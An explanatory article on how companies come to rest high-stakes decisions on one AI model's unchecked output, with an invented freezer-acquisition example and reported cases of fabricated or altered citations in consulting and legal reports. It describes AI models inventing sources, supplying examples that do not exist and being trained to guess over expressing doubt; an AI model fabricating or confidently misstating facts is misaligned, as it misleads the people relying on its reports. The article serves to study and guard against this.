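# Single-model dependency in high-stakes corporate decisions: how organisations audit and record reliance on one AI source

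## What it means for a decision to rest on one AI model

Companies use AI systems to look up facts, summarise documents and draft the papers that managers and boards use to make decisions. A decision has a single-model dependency when at least one critical claim behind it is supported only by one AI model's unverified output. A claim is critical if the decision would change were the claim false, and output is unverified if nobody has checked it against evidence that the model did not produce. An unverified claim may well be true.

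In an invented example, the board of a medical-equipment company is considering buying a smaller firm that makes laboratory freezers. An analyst asks a chatbot how large the European market for such freezers is, and it answers €1.8 billion a year, growing at 9%. She puts the figure in a market overview. The strategy team copies it into a briefing for the finance director, and the deal team copies it from the briefing into the valuation. The board paper then cites all three documents for the figure. The directors see the same number in three places and approve a price of €140 million, which they would have refused if they had thought the market was half that size. Nobody at the company has consulted trade statistics, a competitor's accounts or a customer survey.

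In this example, the board paper is the decision paper, meaning the memo, board paper or report that people use to make a decision. Even if it includes eighty pages of audited accounts and careful legal advice, the purchase still depends on one AI model, because it depends on the claim about the market, which rests on that model alone.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Much of the advice to companies about "AI dependency" is about supplier dependency, which means relying on one AI vendor to keep a service running. This is a separate problem from relying on one model's answers to be right. *Operational Dependency & Concentration Risk*, a practitioner's online guide to supplier dependency, covers outages, sudden price rises and vendors withdrawing models at short notice. It recommends a map of every vendor the firm relies on, a fallback that staff have tested, exit rights in the contract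 and a continuity plan. Its template for recording a dependency has entries for recovery time, fallback and notice period but none for the accuracy of the answers, so a company could complete it and still base an acquisition on an unchecked figure.

Depending on one vendor and relying on one unchecked answer are separate problems. A firm with five AI vendors can still base a decision on an unchecked answer from one of them, while a firm with a single vendor can check every answer it gets. The problems also need different remedies. A standby vendor keeps the analysts working through an outage but doesn't verify the €1.8 billion figure. Comparing the figure with customs data would settle whether to trust it, but wouldn't help when the chatbot is down.

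### From prompt to approval

The freezer figure lost some context each time someone passed it on. It began as the answer to a prompt, the question the analyst typed, and its meaning depended on her wording. For example, "laboratory freezers" may or may not have included service contracts or hospital blood storage. A slightly different question might have produced a different number. Unless she saved the exchange, her wording was lost when she closed the window.

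When she pasted the answer into her draft, she left out that a chatbot had written it, the date, and the version of the model. If the answer had carried a caveat such as "estimates vary", the strategy team probably cut it when they shortened her overview. Summaries tend to drop qualifications, for example by replacing a range of €1.2 to €2.4 billion with its midpoint, whether a person or an AI model writes them.

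The decision paper listed the overview, the briefing and the valuation side by side as references, without showing the order in which they were produced, so a director could not see that each was copied from the one before. After the vote, the minutes recorded that the board had considered the paper and approved the purchase. By then perhaps one person in the company knew where the number came from, and nobody had asked her.

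Everyone in this example behaved normally. Directors are short of time, so staff write briefly for them. But the origin becomes harder to recover with each step, and an auditor a year later has to reconstruct an exchange that the analyst could have saved in a minute.

Three faults can hide along such a path:

- An unflagged claim is an AI-produced statement that reaches its reader with no sign that AI produced it, or that it is a guess or unchecked.
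- Source conflation is the merging, altering or misattributing of sources, or the counting of one origin as several.
- Correlated error is the tendency of models, or of repeated uses of one model, to be wrong on the same questions.

The board's €1.8 billion figure was an unflagged claim, and the three references to it were a case of source conflation. Correlated error would arise if the finance director asked a second chatbot and got nearly the same wrong number, perhaps because both models had learned from the same bad web page. Statisticians define the effective number of sources as the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For the board's three documents, that number is one. The finance director needed an independent check, which tests a claim against evidence whose errors do not depend on the model that made it. Automation bias,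 the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should make them doubt it, makes people less likely to seek such a check.

### Why fluent text is no evidence of truth

The AI behind a chatbot is a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. It computes which pieces are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, which adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit. The law firm Mallesons explains in a note on accuracy that developers then train the model further with examples and human ratings to make its responses helpful and less harmful. Developers may also connect the finished product to tools such as web search.

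A sentence written by a language model can read the same whether the number in it is right or wrong. Market reports state market sizes and growth rates in an exact, confident style, and a model trained on thousands of them can reproduce that style even when it doesn't have the correct figure. Readers therefore can't take a model's polished writing as a sign of research. They have some justification for doing so with a human analyst, who has usually read something about freezer demand before writing a clear paragraph on it.

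The usual word for this failure is hallucination. The accounting and consulting firm EY, in a January 2026 paper on its own use of language models, defines it as generating factually incorrect or misleading information. Part of the cause is how developers reward their models. Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the business magazine Raconteur that current training "incentivises guessing over expressing uncertainty". He and his co-authors think developers could, in principle, change those incentives by penalising errors.

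Good models are right most of the time on many kinds of question, and a measured record of accuracy on similar questions is evidence that an answer is right. How well the answer is written adds nothing to that evidence. Even with a good record, a decision is still exposed to error if it depends on several of the model's claims all being true. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 95 times in 100 and that a decision paper rests on ten of its critical claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The board then has about a 40% chance of relying on at least one false critical claim, and it cannot tell from the paper which claims are false, if any.

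### How far firms use AI for research and analysis

Consulting firms write many of the papers that other companies use to make decisions. The Management Consultancies Association, a trade body whose members make up over half of the British industry, reports in *UK CONSULTANTS FORECAST HIGHER GROWTH* (2026) on a survey of more than 1,000 consultants. According to the survey, 77% of firms have integrated AI or let staff use it, and 76% use it to search for information and do research, up 9% on the year before. The association's chief executive, Tamzen Isacsson, told Raconteur that around 69% use AI for data analysis and about two thirds use it to generate written content. She added that firms combine it with human expertise to keep the output accurate.

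That is a trade body's assurance about its own members, and the magazine carried it in an article on consulting reports with invented references. LexisNexis' *AI Is Accelerating Consulting and Introducing Risk* is less reassuring. It cites an industry report for 2026 in which 54% of consultants admit to using AI tools without approval and 35% say their organisation has no formal AI policy. These figures also deserve caution, because LexisNexis is promoting its own material to worried consultants on the same page.

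The best current figures for companies in general come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, and 47% said it was scaling chatbots across the enterprise. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own, are less common. The McKinsey figure closest to research work, cited in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, is that 11% of respondents are scaling agents in knowledge management.

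Half of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs told Tinkoff and colleagues that it helps them make better decisions, and the share was much the same for top executives as for junior staff. This figure reflects respondents' own impressions of their decisions. A year earlier, 30% of McKinsey's respondents had reported a negative consequence from AI inaccuracy, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. Entrepreneur's *CEOs Are Making Billion-Dollar Decisions Based on AI-Generated Data They Can't Verify* cites a Diligent Institute finding that 64% of directors of US public companies use AI to help with their work.

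None of these percentages counts decisions or the claims that somebody checked. Tinkoff and colleagues come closest by asking whether an organisation has determined when a person must validate model output. The roughly 6% of respondents who credit AI with large financial gains were more likely than others to follow such practices. But an organisation can have a rule about validation without having validated the market size in a particular board paper. The surveys support the view that most large firms have the conditions for single-model dependency, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

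### Where the term comes from

The phrase "single-model dependency" appears mainly in writing that recommends buying access to more models. *The Hidden Cost of AI Dependency*, by the maker of a platform called Magai, warns of firms "locked into single-model dependencies", by which it means outages, price changes and the difficulty of switching. It recommends Magai, which offers several companies' models through one subscription. *The one-model trap*, on the trade site OODA Loop, describes much the same risks to availability, cost and governance. The online magazine Coruzant uses the phrase more loosely, for overspending, uneven quality and complacency. It comes close to the problem of unchecked claims when it describes teams that stop questioning answers which "sound confident but are subtly wrong". It suggests putting the same question to several chat systems and looking for inconsistencies.

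Companies that sell access to many models benefit if the accepted remedy for relying on one model is to consult several. The advice may still be sound, and it also has supporters with no commercial stake. *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, from Australia's public research agency CSIRO, describes systems that put one decision to several models and then take the majority answer, accept only identical answers, or hand the outputs to a human operator. But the advice needs testing, because it works only to the extent that the models fail on different questions. In *Why consensus is not verification*, written for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland (2026) warns that agreement among models often reflects shared blind spots. He discusses Perplexity's Model Council, a product launched in February that sends each query to three models and has a fourth combine the answers.

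Concern about resting a grave decision on one source long predates AI models. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had an active biological weapons programme. According to the National Security Archive, a key part of that case depended on a single informant, code-named Curveball, whose credibility was already in serious doubt. He turned out to be a fabricator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, a US commission reported in 2005 that the agencies' reliance on him and their failure to scrutinise his claims were the "primary reason" for their misjudgement. His story had also influenced assessments of matters on which he claimed no inside knowledge. The commission also found that the October 2002 intelligence estimate had failed to tell policymakers that the reliance on him was nearly total.

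The acquisition had the same reporting failure as the Curveball case, in which one Iraqi informant's claims were used to support the 2003 invasion. In both, the decision-makers could not see from the paper in front of them that a central judgement had one source. The stakes were lower in the acquisition, and the chatbot, unlike Curveball, had no motive to make up a story.

### Who handles the risk inside a company

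Organisations usually track such dangers in a risk register, which lists each risk with its cause, likelihood, impact, controls, owner and review date. Managers commonly own the risks in the business they run, risk staff set the rules and challenge the managers' judgements, and internal auditors, who answer to the board, test whether the rules work in practice. At the freezer company, the head of acquisitions would own the risk of a wrong market figure. Risk staff might require an independent check on every critical claim, and the auditors might review ten past deals to see whether anyone had done one. AI risks often lack such an owner, and Rework's *AI Risk Register*, a software vendor's guide, describes their ownership as still unsettled in most organisations.

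Banks have been writing about reliance on models the longest, because they have used statistical models for lending and trading for decades. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank acts on model results that are wrong or misused, including when people misunderstand a sound model's limits. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. The people who validated a model were generally to be neither its developers nor its users, and to have no stake in the result. Internal audit was to assess the whole arrangement, and the board was to keep the risk within its tolerance.

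American bank regulators replaced that text in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and asks banks to consider risk in aggregate, including correlated error, where several models share assumptions, data or methods and go wrong together. But a footnote excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own governance. A bank can therefore follow the guidance closely and have an inventory entry and a validation report for its credit-scoring model, but neither for the chatbot answer in its own acquisition paper. The guidance is also not enforceable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of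 generative AI.

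## How AI-written claims reach decision-makers unmarked

A director who reads an AI-produced statement in a board paper needs to know that AI wrote it, how sure the model was, and whether anyone has checked it. An unflagged claim lacks at least one of these details. A footer that reads "prepared with AI assistance" shows that AI was used but not whether anyone checked the claims. An analyst might also check a chatbot's figure against customs data and then paste it into a draft without mentioning either source, so later readers cannot tell that the figure is sound.

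Text copied out of a chat window loses any sign that an AI wrote it, because plain text carries no record of the program that produced it. Readers often cannot see how uncertain the model's answer was, because the model may assign almost equal probability to several answers while the software normally shows only one. A missing fact-check is the hardest omission to notice, since nobody writes "I did not look this up" beside a number. Readers tend to assume that someone checked it, particularly when they have paid a well-known firm for the work.

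### The Deloitte report in Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who miss their obligations. In December 2024 the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000 to review whether the system followed the law and the department's policy.

DEWR agreed that Deloitte could use AI only to help analyse the system's code, with a tool built on an OpenAI model and running inside the department's own computing environment. Deloitte wrote in a letter of 2 September 2025, now public as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), that shortly before delivery its staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house chatbot, for two "publishing related tasks". They used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case, and to complete and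 format the report's citations from a list of sources.

Both tasks look clerical, but a language model asked to complete a citation can supply the missing author, volume and page range even if the article does not exist.

Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show that a department official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" on 1 July, before publication, including broken web links in eleven footnotes. Staff later checked every reference and rated the sources behind all eleven links accurate. The four works that a newspaper would soon question had no web links, so a check for broken links could not have flagged them.

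Deloitte cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Sydney University, in six footnotes, each with page numbers, but Crawford had never written it. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, told Associated Press (2025) that this was the first error he noticed. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

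The Australian Financial Review put questions to Deloitte on 22 August. The same day, the firm assured DEWR in writing that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. Five days later, the newspaper found an error in the body of the report. Deloitte had quoted a judge, whose name it misspelled, on who must prove a welfare debt, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders in Amato v Commonwealth, a 2019 case about automated debt collection. The orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Rudge considered this worse than the invented books, because Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report to judge its own legal compliance.

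Deloitte did not publicly blame AI for the errors, and did not respond when Associated Press asked. But in its September letter to the Department of Finance, it had privately attributed the wrong citations to the AI tools and said that its own review had corrected some errors and missed others. It did not mention the invented quotation, and it claimed that DEWR already knew the cause of the errors. *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an article in HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers, quotes the correspondence that followed. A DEWR deputy secretary replied that nobody had told the department about AI's part in the errors, and on 12 September Deloitte withdrew the claim. The firm also acknowledged that its staff had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

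The revised report, which DEWR published on 3 October, was the first version to disclose AI use. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a reposted press article, places the disclosure in the methodology section. The disclosure named the tool that DEWR had approved and hosted but, according to HRD, did not name ChatGPT or MyAssist, which were used on the citations. A reader who trusted the disclosure would therefore have thought AI was used in the code analysis and had no reason to suspect it was used in the footnotes.

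Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. Officials told the Senate that this was A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Some reports wrongly give the refund as US$290,000, which is roughly the value of the whole contract. One of them is *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an investigation into another Deloitte report by the Canadian news site The Independent. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The partner in charge is leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

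### When the references fail and the findings "stand"

According to Region (2025), a Canberra news site, Deloitte wrote in the revised version that its changes did not affect the "substantive content, findings and recommendations". DEWR also kept the recommendations. Both may be right, because much of the review concerned software, and a consultant who has read the code can report what it does without citing a law journal. An invented reference leaves a claim with less support, but the claim may still be true.

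However, the assurance is consistent with two accounts of how the report was written. Deloitte's staff may have drawn their conclusions from real sources, whose titles the AI tool then garbled. Or they may have reached their conclusions first and added references for show. Rudge suspected the second, and told the Associated Press that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy".

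The list of corrections that Deloitte sent to DEWR contains evidence of both garbled references and a search for new support. Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney with the right journal, year, volume and issue but a title that does not exist, which looks like garbling. It had also cited an invented book by Crawford six times, each with its own page range, and it replaced all six references with the same co-written chapter on "machine-made laws", without page numbers. It replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on social security with a real one by her on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office, and added a work on regulation by two other authors. A formatting error would not normally change an article's subject, so these corrections look more like a search for new support. Rudge read them the same way, complaining that several new references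 had replaced one fake.

Even the correct Carney reference raised a problem. The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited Carney's article to support redesigning the computer system, but the article argued against a kind of rigid welfare rule. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and defended its recommendation on engineering grounds, which may be good but do not depend on the article.

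A client in this position can sort the findings by what still supports them. Findings that rest on code, interviews or documents can stand without the footnote if the client can inspect that evidence. A finding supported only by an invented source is unverified, and the consultant's confidence in it is not an independent check. The client can also ask for the source list and draft citations that went into the AI tool. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that both existed, and they would show whether the software corrupted good references or was never given them.

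Natalie James, DEWR's secretary, objected to the idea that her department should have caught the errors. According to The Nightly's *Disgraced CFMEU boss Zach Smith set to keep government-run industry forum slot*, she told senators, "My people should not be checking a third-party provider's footnotes." She had paid for expert work and was entitled to expect accurate references, but a modest check would probably have exposed the problem. DEWR's staff later failed to find a source cited in about twenty of the final report's 141 footnotes, so someone who looked up ten at random would have had roughly an 80% chance of finding at least one of those. DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

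### Rules that failed at two other firms

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a health workforce plan that it had bought from Deloitte for nearly C$1.6 million. The plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring, according to CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use*. In November The Independent reported that at least four of the plan's citations led to papers that do not exist or appear not to.

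Two of the citations supported claims about cost. Deloitte wrote that paying staff to stay costs less over time than recruiting and training new ones, and cited a study by Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and her colleagues. MacLeod told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for one. For a claim that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy, Deloitte cited a paper whose supposed co-author, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said it "does not exist".

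These references mattered more than most of those in Australia because they concerned whether bonuses cost less than recruitment, which can't be answered without data. If the province chose bonuses because it believed they were cheaper, the claim was critical, but nobody has shown publicly that any decision depended on it. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Deloitte Canada as saying that it stood behind its recommendations and had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations". It is unclear from this response what evidence, if any, supported the cost claims.

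Deloitte Canada had advised Canadian companies to build trust in generative AI through transparency, but its own plan was still on the province's website on 22 November with no disclosure of AI use. The Independent reported in *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* that the province had asked the firm to review the whole document. The provincial accounting body opened an investigation, but FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, reported in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the accounting body will not be investigating after all.

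The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell broke its own detailed rules. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in the Prince Global Holdings case (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The motion contained invented or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reported that the opposing lawyers, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in it. On 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge.

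Dietderich wrote that the firm had comprehensive policies and training on AI, but admitted that it had not followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The errors therefore got past two safeguards, the firm's rules on AI and its ordinary review of citations, which should catch a wrong reference whoever wrote it.

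Deloitte Australia's safeguards failed in a similar way. Its staff had been trained to review AI output against source materials, and a review did take place. Neither firm has publicly explained why its reviewers missed the errors. One plausible reason is that reviews are less effective when AI-written text is not marked. A reviewer who does not know that a chatbot completed a footnote will read it as a colleague's work and look for misspellings and misplaced commas, because colleagues rarely cite books that do not exist.

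Outsiders found the errors at both firms. In court, the opposing side pays lawyers to look for weaknesses in a filing, but boards seldom have such an opponent. In the freezer acquisition, the seller would have had no reason to tell the buyer that its estimate of the market was too high.

### Why a model's wording is a poor guide to its doubt

Readers could do without labels and judge how sure the model was from its wording if the confidence it expressed tracked its accuracy, a property called calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things she calls 80% likely turn out to be true. To test a model in the same way, a researcher collects several hundred answers with the model's stated confidence in each, groups them by confidence, and counts the correct answers in each group. If a model claimed 90% confidence in 200 answers and got 140 of them right, its accuracy was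 70% and it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Good calibration is useful, but it is not enough to identify which answers are wrong. A model that is right on 80% of questions and labels every answer "80% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but a finance director cannot use that label to tell the wrong answers from the right ones. She needs a model whose confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

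Most chatbot answers make a claim, such as "the freezer market is worth €1.8 billion", without stating any confidence in it. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, so it may give the digit 8 a high probability only because the digit fits the pattern of the sentence. A hedge such as "probably" is also predicted text. Developers can train a model to hedge more when it is more often wrong, but a reader cannot tell from the word "probably" whether that training worked for questions about freezers.

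Current training can also reward guessing, as Santosh Vempala complained. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points and the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

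But no single penalty for wrong answers suits every user. Someone who wants ideas for a product name loses little from a bad guess, while a board about to spend €140 million might want 99% confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points. The developer sets the penalty without knowing who is asking, so a model that abstains sensibly on average can still answer too readily for a decision paper.

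Doubt is especially hard to see in a citation. A writer can put "roughly" before a market estimate, but the standard format for citing a journal article includes the volume, issue and page, with no way to show that the article may not exist. Deloitte's citation of an invented article by Adams included all three details, which made it look as though someone had consulted the journal.

### Disclosure, labels and detectors

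HRD reports that Australian officials have told major consulting firms to expect a requirement to disclose where they use generative AI on government contracts, and that some agencies already include such clauses in their agreements. Disclosure would have helped DEWR if Deloitte had named the right tasks before publication, because the department would have had a reason to look up the citations if it had known a chatbot completed them.

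However, DEWR already had an agreement with Deloitte about AI, and Deloitte's staff went beyond it. A disclosure rule relies on busy people to recognise that a small task counts as AI use and to report it. Disclosure will also become less informative as AI use spreads. If nearly every consultant uses AI for research, a statement that AI helped with a report will be true of nearly every report, and readers won't learn from it which claims AI produced or whether anyone checked them.

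A label on each claim can supply that information. For the freezer figure it might have read: "Chatbot answer, 3 March; analyst's estimate of confidence: low; not checked." Once someone checks the figure, the last part could give her name, the date and the customs data she used. The analyst can write the label in a minute, but it has to stay attached when the strategy team copies the figure. It does not prevent mistakes or lies, since someone can write "checked" without checking. But it names the person who claimed to have checked, so a later reader knows whom to ask.

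A model's stated confidence, such as "90%", is useful if someone has measured the model's calibration on similar questions. Otherwise it adds a precise-looking number to an unchecked claim, and readers may mistake that number for the result of a check. An analyst's plain description of the evidence, such as "one source, not verified", is often more informative.

Detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a passage, are meant to identify AI text even when nobody has disclosed it. Their usefulness depends on how common AI text is as well as on how accurate they are. Suppose AI wrote 200 of the 1,000 paragraphs in a firm's board papers, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 160 AI paragraphs and 40 human ones, so a fifth of its flags are wrong, and it misses the other 40 AI paragraphs. Rewriting AI text in one's own words removes much of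 the evidence a detector relies on but can leave any false claims in place.

An AI-text detector would have been a poor tool for checking the Deloitte reports. The firm says AI handled citations and a short summary, and a footnote is too short to judge by its style. Rudge noticed a book that he thought could not exist, and MacLeod noticed a study credited to her that she had never done. Anyone can make a similar check by searching for a title in a library catalogue, and this catches an invented source whether a person or a machine invented it.

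The main objection to claim-level labels is that people stop reading them. If AI helped with most of an eighty-page board paper, labelling every AI-assisted sentence would produce hundreds of labels, nearly all on statements that do not affect the vote. Directors would soon skip them all, including those on claims that do affect it, such as the market size.

The answer is to label only the critical claims. A typical acquisition might depend on ten, which fit on one page at the front of the board paper, with the source of each and how it was checked. Directors can read ten lines, and a blank in the checks column is easier to notice than a missing footnote. However, whoever writes the paper may misjudge which claims are critical. Deloitte's staff, for example, presumably saw the citations as formatting. A colleague who did not write the paper can reduce this risk by asking which claims behind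 each main conclusion would change the board's mind if they were false.

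## How sources get invented, altered or counted twice

Source conflation can leave a footnote looking normal even when the source does not exist, does not support the sentence, or was written by someone with no basis for the claim. Readers usually assume that none of these problems is present.

Much of the evidence on consulting firms comes from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of reviews of the firms' published reports. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and checks citations, and it advertises it in each review. The company benefits when readers worry about false citations, so its counts need the same caution as any vendor's. But anyone can check many of its findings by searching for a title or opening a cited page.

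### Five faults in citations

The simplest fault is an invented source. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Middle East cited a 2024 article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. The reference had three authors, a volume, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, but GPTZero found no trace of the article. Invented papers can also list real people as authors. Deloitte cited such papers in a health plan it sold to Newfoundland and Labrador, and some of the supposed co-authors said they had never worked together (Fortune, 2025).

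Other references point to a real source but change its details. The accounting and consulting network KPMG cited a Computer Weekly article under a slightly wrong title and named the bank ING as its author, when ING was the article's subject. Fortune (2026) reports that AI models have made similar changes to references in academic papers, guessing an author's first name from initials and adding or dropping co-authors. Readers can often still find an altered source with some searching.

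A citation can name a real source that doesn't support the claim, and searching for the title won't reveal the error. PwC Middle East wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles and cited the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook, which gives the number as 3.58 million. GPTZero found the 13 million figure elsewhere in the agency's data, where it was the number of electric cars sold. GPTZero thinks an AI tool took the wrong number from a web page.

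A writer can also credit a claim to the wrong source. KPMG attributed a blog post about Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport body, to TfL itself. A blogger in Surrey had written it, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. A reader would have mistaken an outsider's account for TfL's own statement.

Finally, one source can look like several. EY Canada wrote that 72% of loyalty schemes had reported theft or fraud, crediting the figure to the payment company Paystone on one page and to the fraud-prevention company Forter on another. Both companies had published the number, but GPTZero traced it to what seems to be a single survey by the polling firm Ipsos in 2017. A reader would have thought that two companies had recently measured the problem. The freezer company's board made the same mistake when it counted three copies of one chatbot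 answer as three sources.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero published its review of the report on 12 June 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). GPTZero judged that five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source, 28 had altered or made-up details, and 12 were too vague to match to any source.

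GPTZero called only 16 of the 28 hallucinations and marked the other 12 "unsure", in most cases because only the title was wrong. Some of those titles look like short descriptions a hurried person might write. For example, KPMG listed a Toyota announcement as "Phase 1 of Woven City Development: Press Release". GPTZero argues that a person would not paraphrase nearly every title in a list of 45.

A company that relies on a report most needs to know whether the sources support the claims. GPTZero judged this for the 33 citations it could match to a source. Its individual verdicts add up as follows.

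| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A reviewer who checked only titles and authors would therefore have rejected 11 KPMG claims that their sources supported, and could have passed two that had no support. The numbers are small and the judgements are GPTZero's own, but they suggest that checking the format of footnotes is a poor way to find unsupported claims.

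One of the two unsupported claims with an accurate citation was about the Swiss bank UBS. KPMG cited a magazine article on the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, but the article does not describe AI agents. UBS told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about it were "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin. Swiss Federal Railways said it was "not accurate" that its AI agents help passengers plan and book journeys. Transport for London called a claim that its agents manage congestion "misleading", and NHS Greater Manchester, part of the British health service, disputed a claim that its agents triage patients.

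These four replies are the best evidence in the case, because each organisation knows what software it runs and none of them sells citation checks. The Financial Times also verified GPTZero's findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*.

For the other case studies, GPTZero compared KPMG's claims with the pages it cited. KPMG cited a 2019 press release from the East Japan Railway Company as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the release does not mention AI. It also cited a Microsoft page about the Dutch telecoms company KPN in which the "agents" are human staff. KPMG wrote that Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, used AI agents to run household appliances and charge electric cars. The closest source GPTZero could find was a press release about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up whose software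 is for businesses and industry. KPMG had apparently treated the two companies as one and added the household details.

GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for companies using AI agents in each country, and that the tool supplied examples whether or not it had found any. If so, the request was partly at fault. The prompt "Give an example of an Austrian utility that uses AI agents" assumes that one exists. Asking "Does any Austrian utility use AI agents? If you find no evidence, answer no" allows the correct answer but does not guarantee it.

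KPMG has not confirmed this account. It told City AM that it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to be published. It also said that it expected staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content". The AI Incident Database lists the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

### The US$200 billion figure in EY's report

EY Canada published a 44-page report in 2025 on fraud in loyalty schemes, such as airline miles. According to Raconteur, a GPTZero review published on 14 May 2026 found that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to sources that do not exist, and that four more "may not exist online". Information Age reported that nearly three-quarters of the references were AI hallucinations, but that share seems to include the four doubtful ones, and without them it is 59%.

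Even the 16 may include articles that once existed. GPTZero calls several citations hallucinated because their web addresses return errors, though it concedes that one of the articles may be gone. Its own definition of an AI-made citation excludes dead links, because people also cite pages that later disappear. Searching a web archive and the publisher's site would help settle these cases.

One figure shows how an invented source can move from one document to another. In its executive summary, EY valued the global loyalty points market at US$200 billion and wrote that customers leave 30% to 50% of the points unused. On page 10, it gave US$200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. The two statements contradict each other, because unused points worth US$200 billion, at most half the total, would imply a total of at least US$400 billion.

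EY's list of resources cited a Forbes article for the smaller market and a McKinsey study, "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", for the unused points. GPTZero found that the link to the Forbes article was broken and that none of the named author's articles matched the title. The McKinsey report did not exist, but GPTZero found its title in a blog post that Financial IT, a British financial technology magazine, had published six months before EY's report. The post valued unused points at more than US$200 billion a year, in nearly the same words as EY's report.

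GPTZero concludes that EY took the reference from the blog. The matching title and wording make this likely, though an AI model could also have given both writers the same invented title. In either case, the cited report does not exist. The US$200 billion figure may still be roughly right, and a real Forbes article from 2020 used the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". But readers cannot use the citation to find out who estimated the value of unused points, or how.

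EY removed the report and said it was reviewing the circumstances of its publication, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. EY also said the study was not connected to any client project. Its consultants had published the report to market their cybersecurity business. However, board papers often take market sizes from free marketing reports, and an analyst may trust one because of the firm's name on the cover.

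### PwC, Accenture and the question of who made the errors

GPTZero reviewed four PwC Middle East reports from 2024 to 2026. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) dates the case to 29 July. Only four citations across the reports met GPTZero's definition of an AI-made citation, but some of the unsupported claims were large. PwC wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used "Citizen Pulse", its method for analysing citizens' feedback. GPTZero found that none of the cited pages supported this and found little public evidence of the method outside the report.

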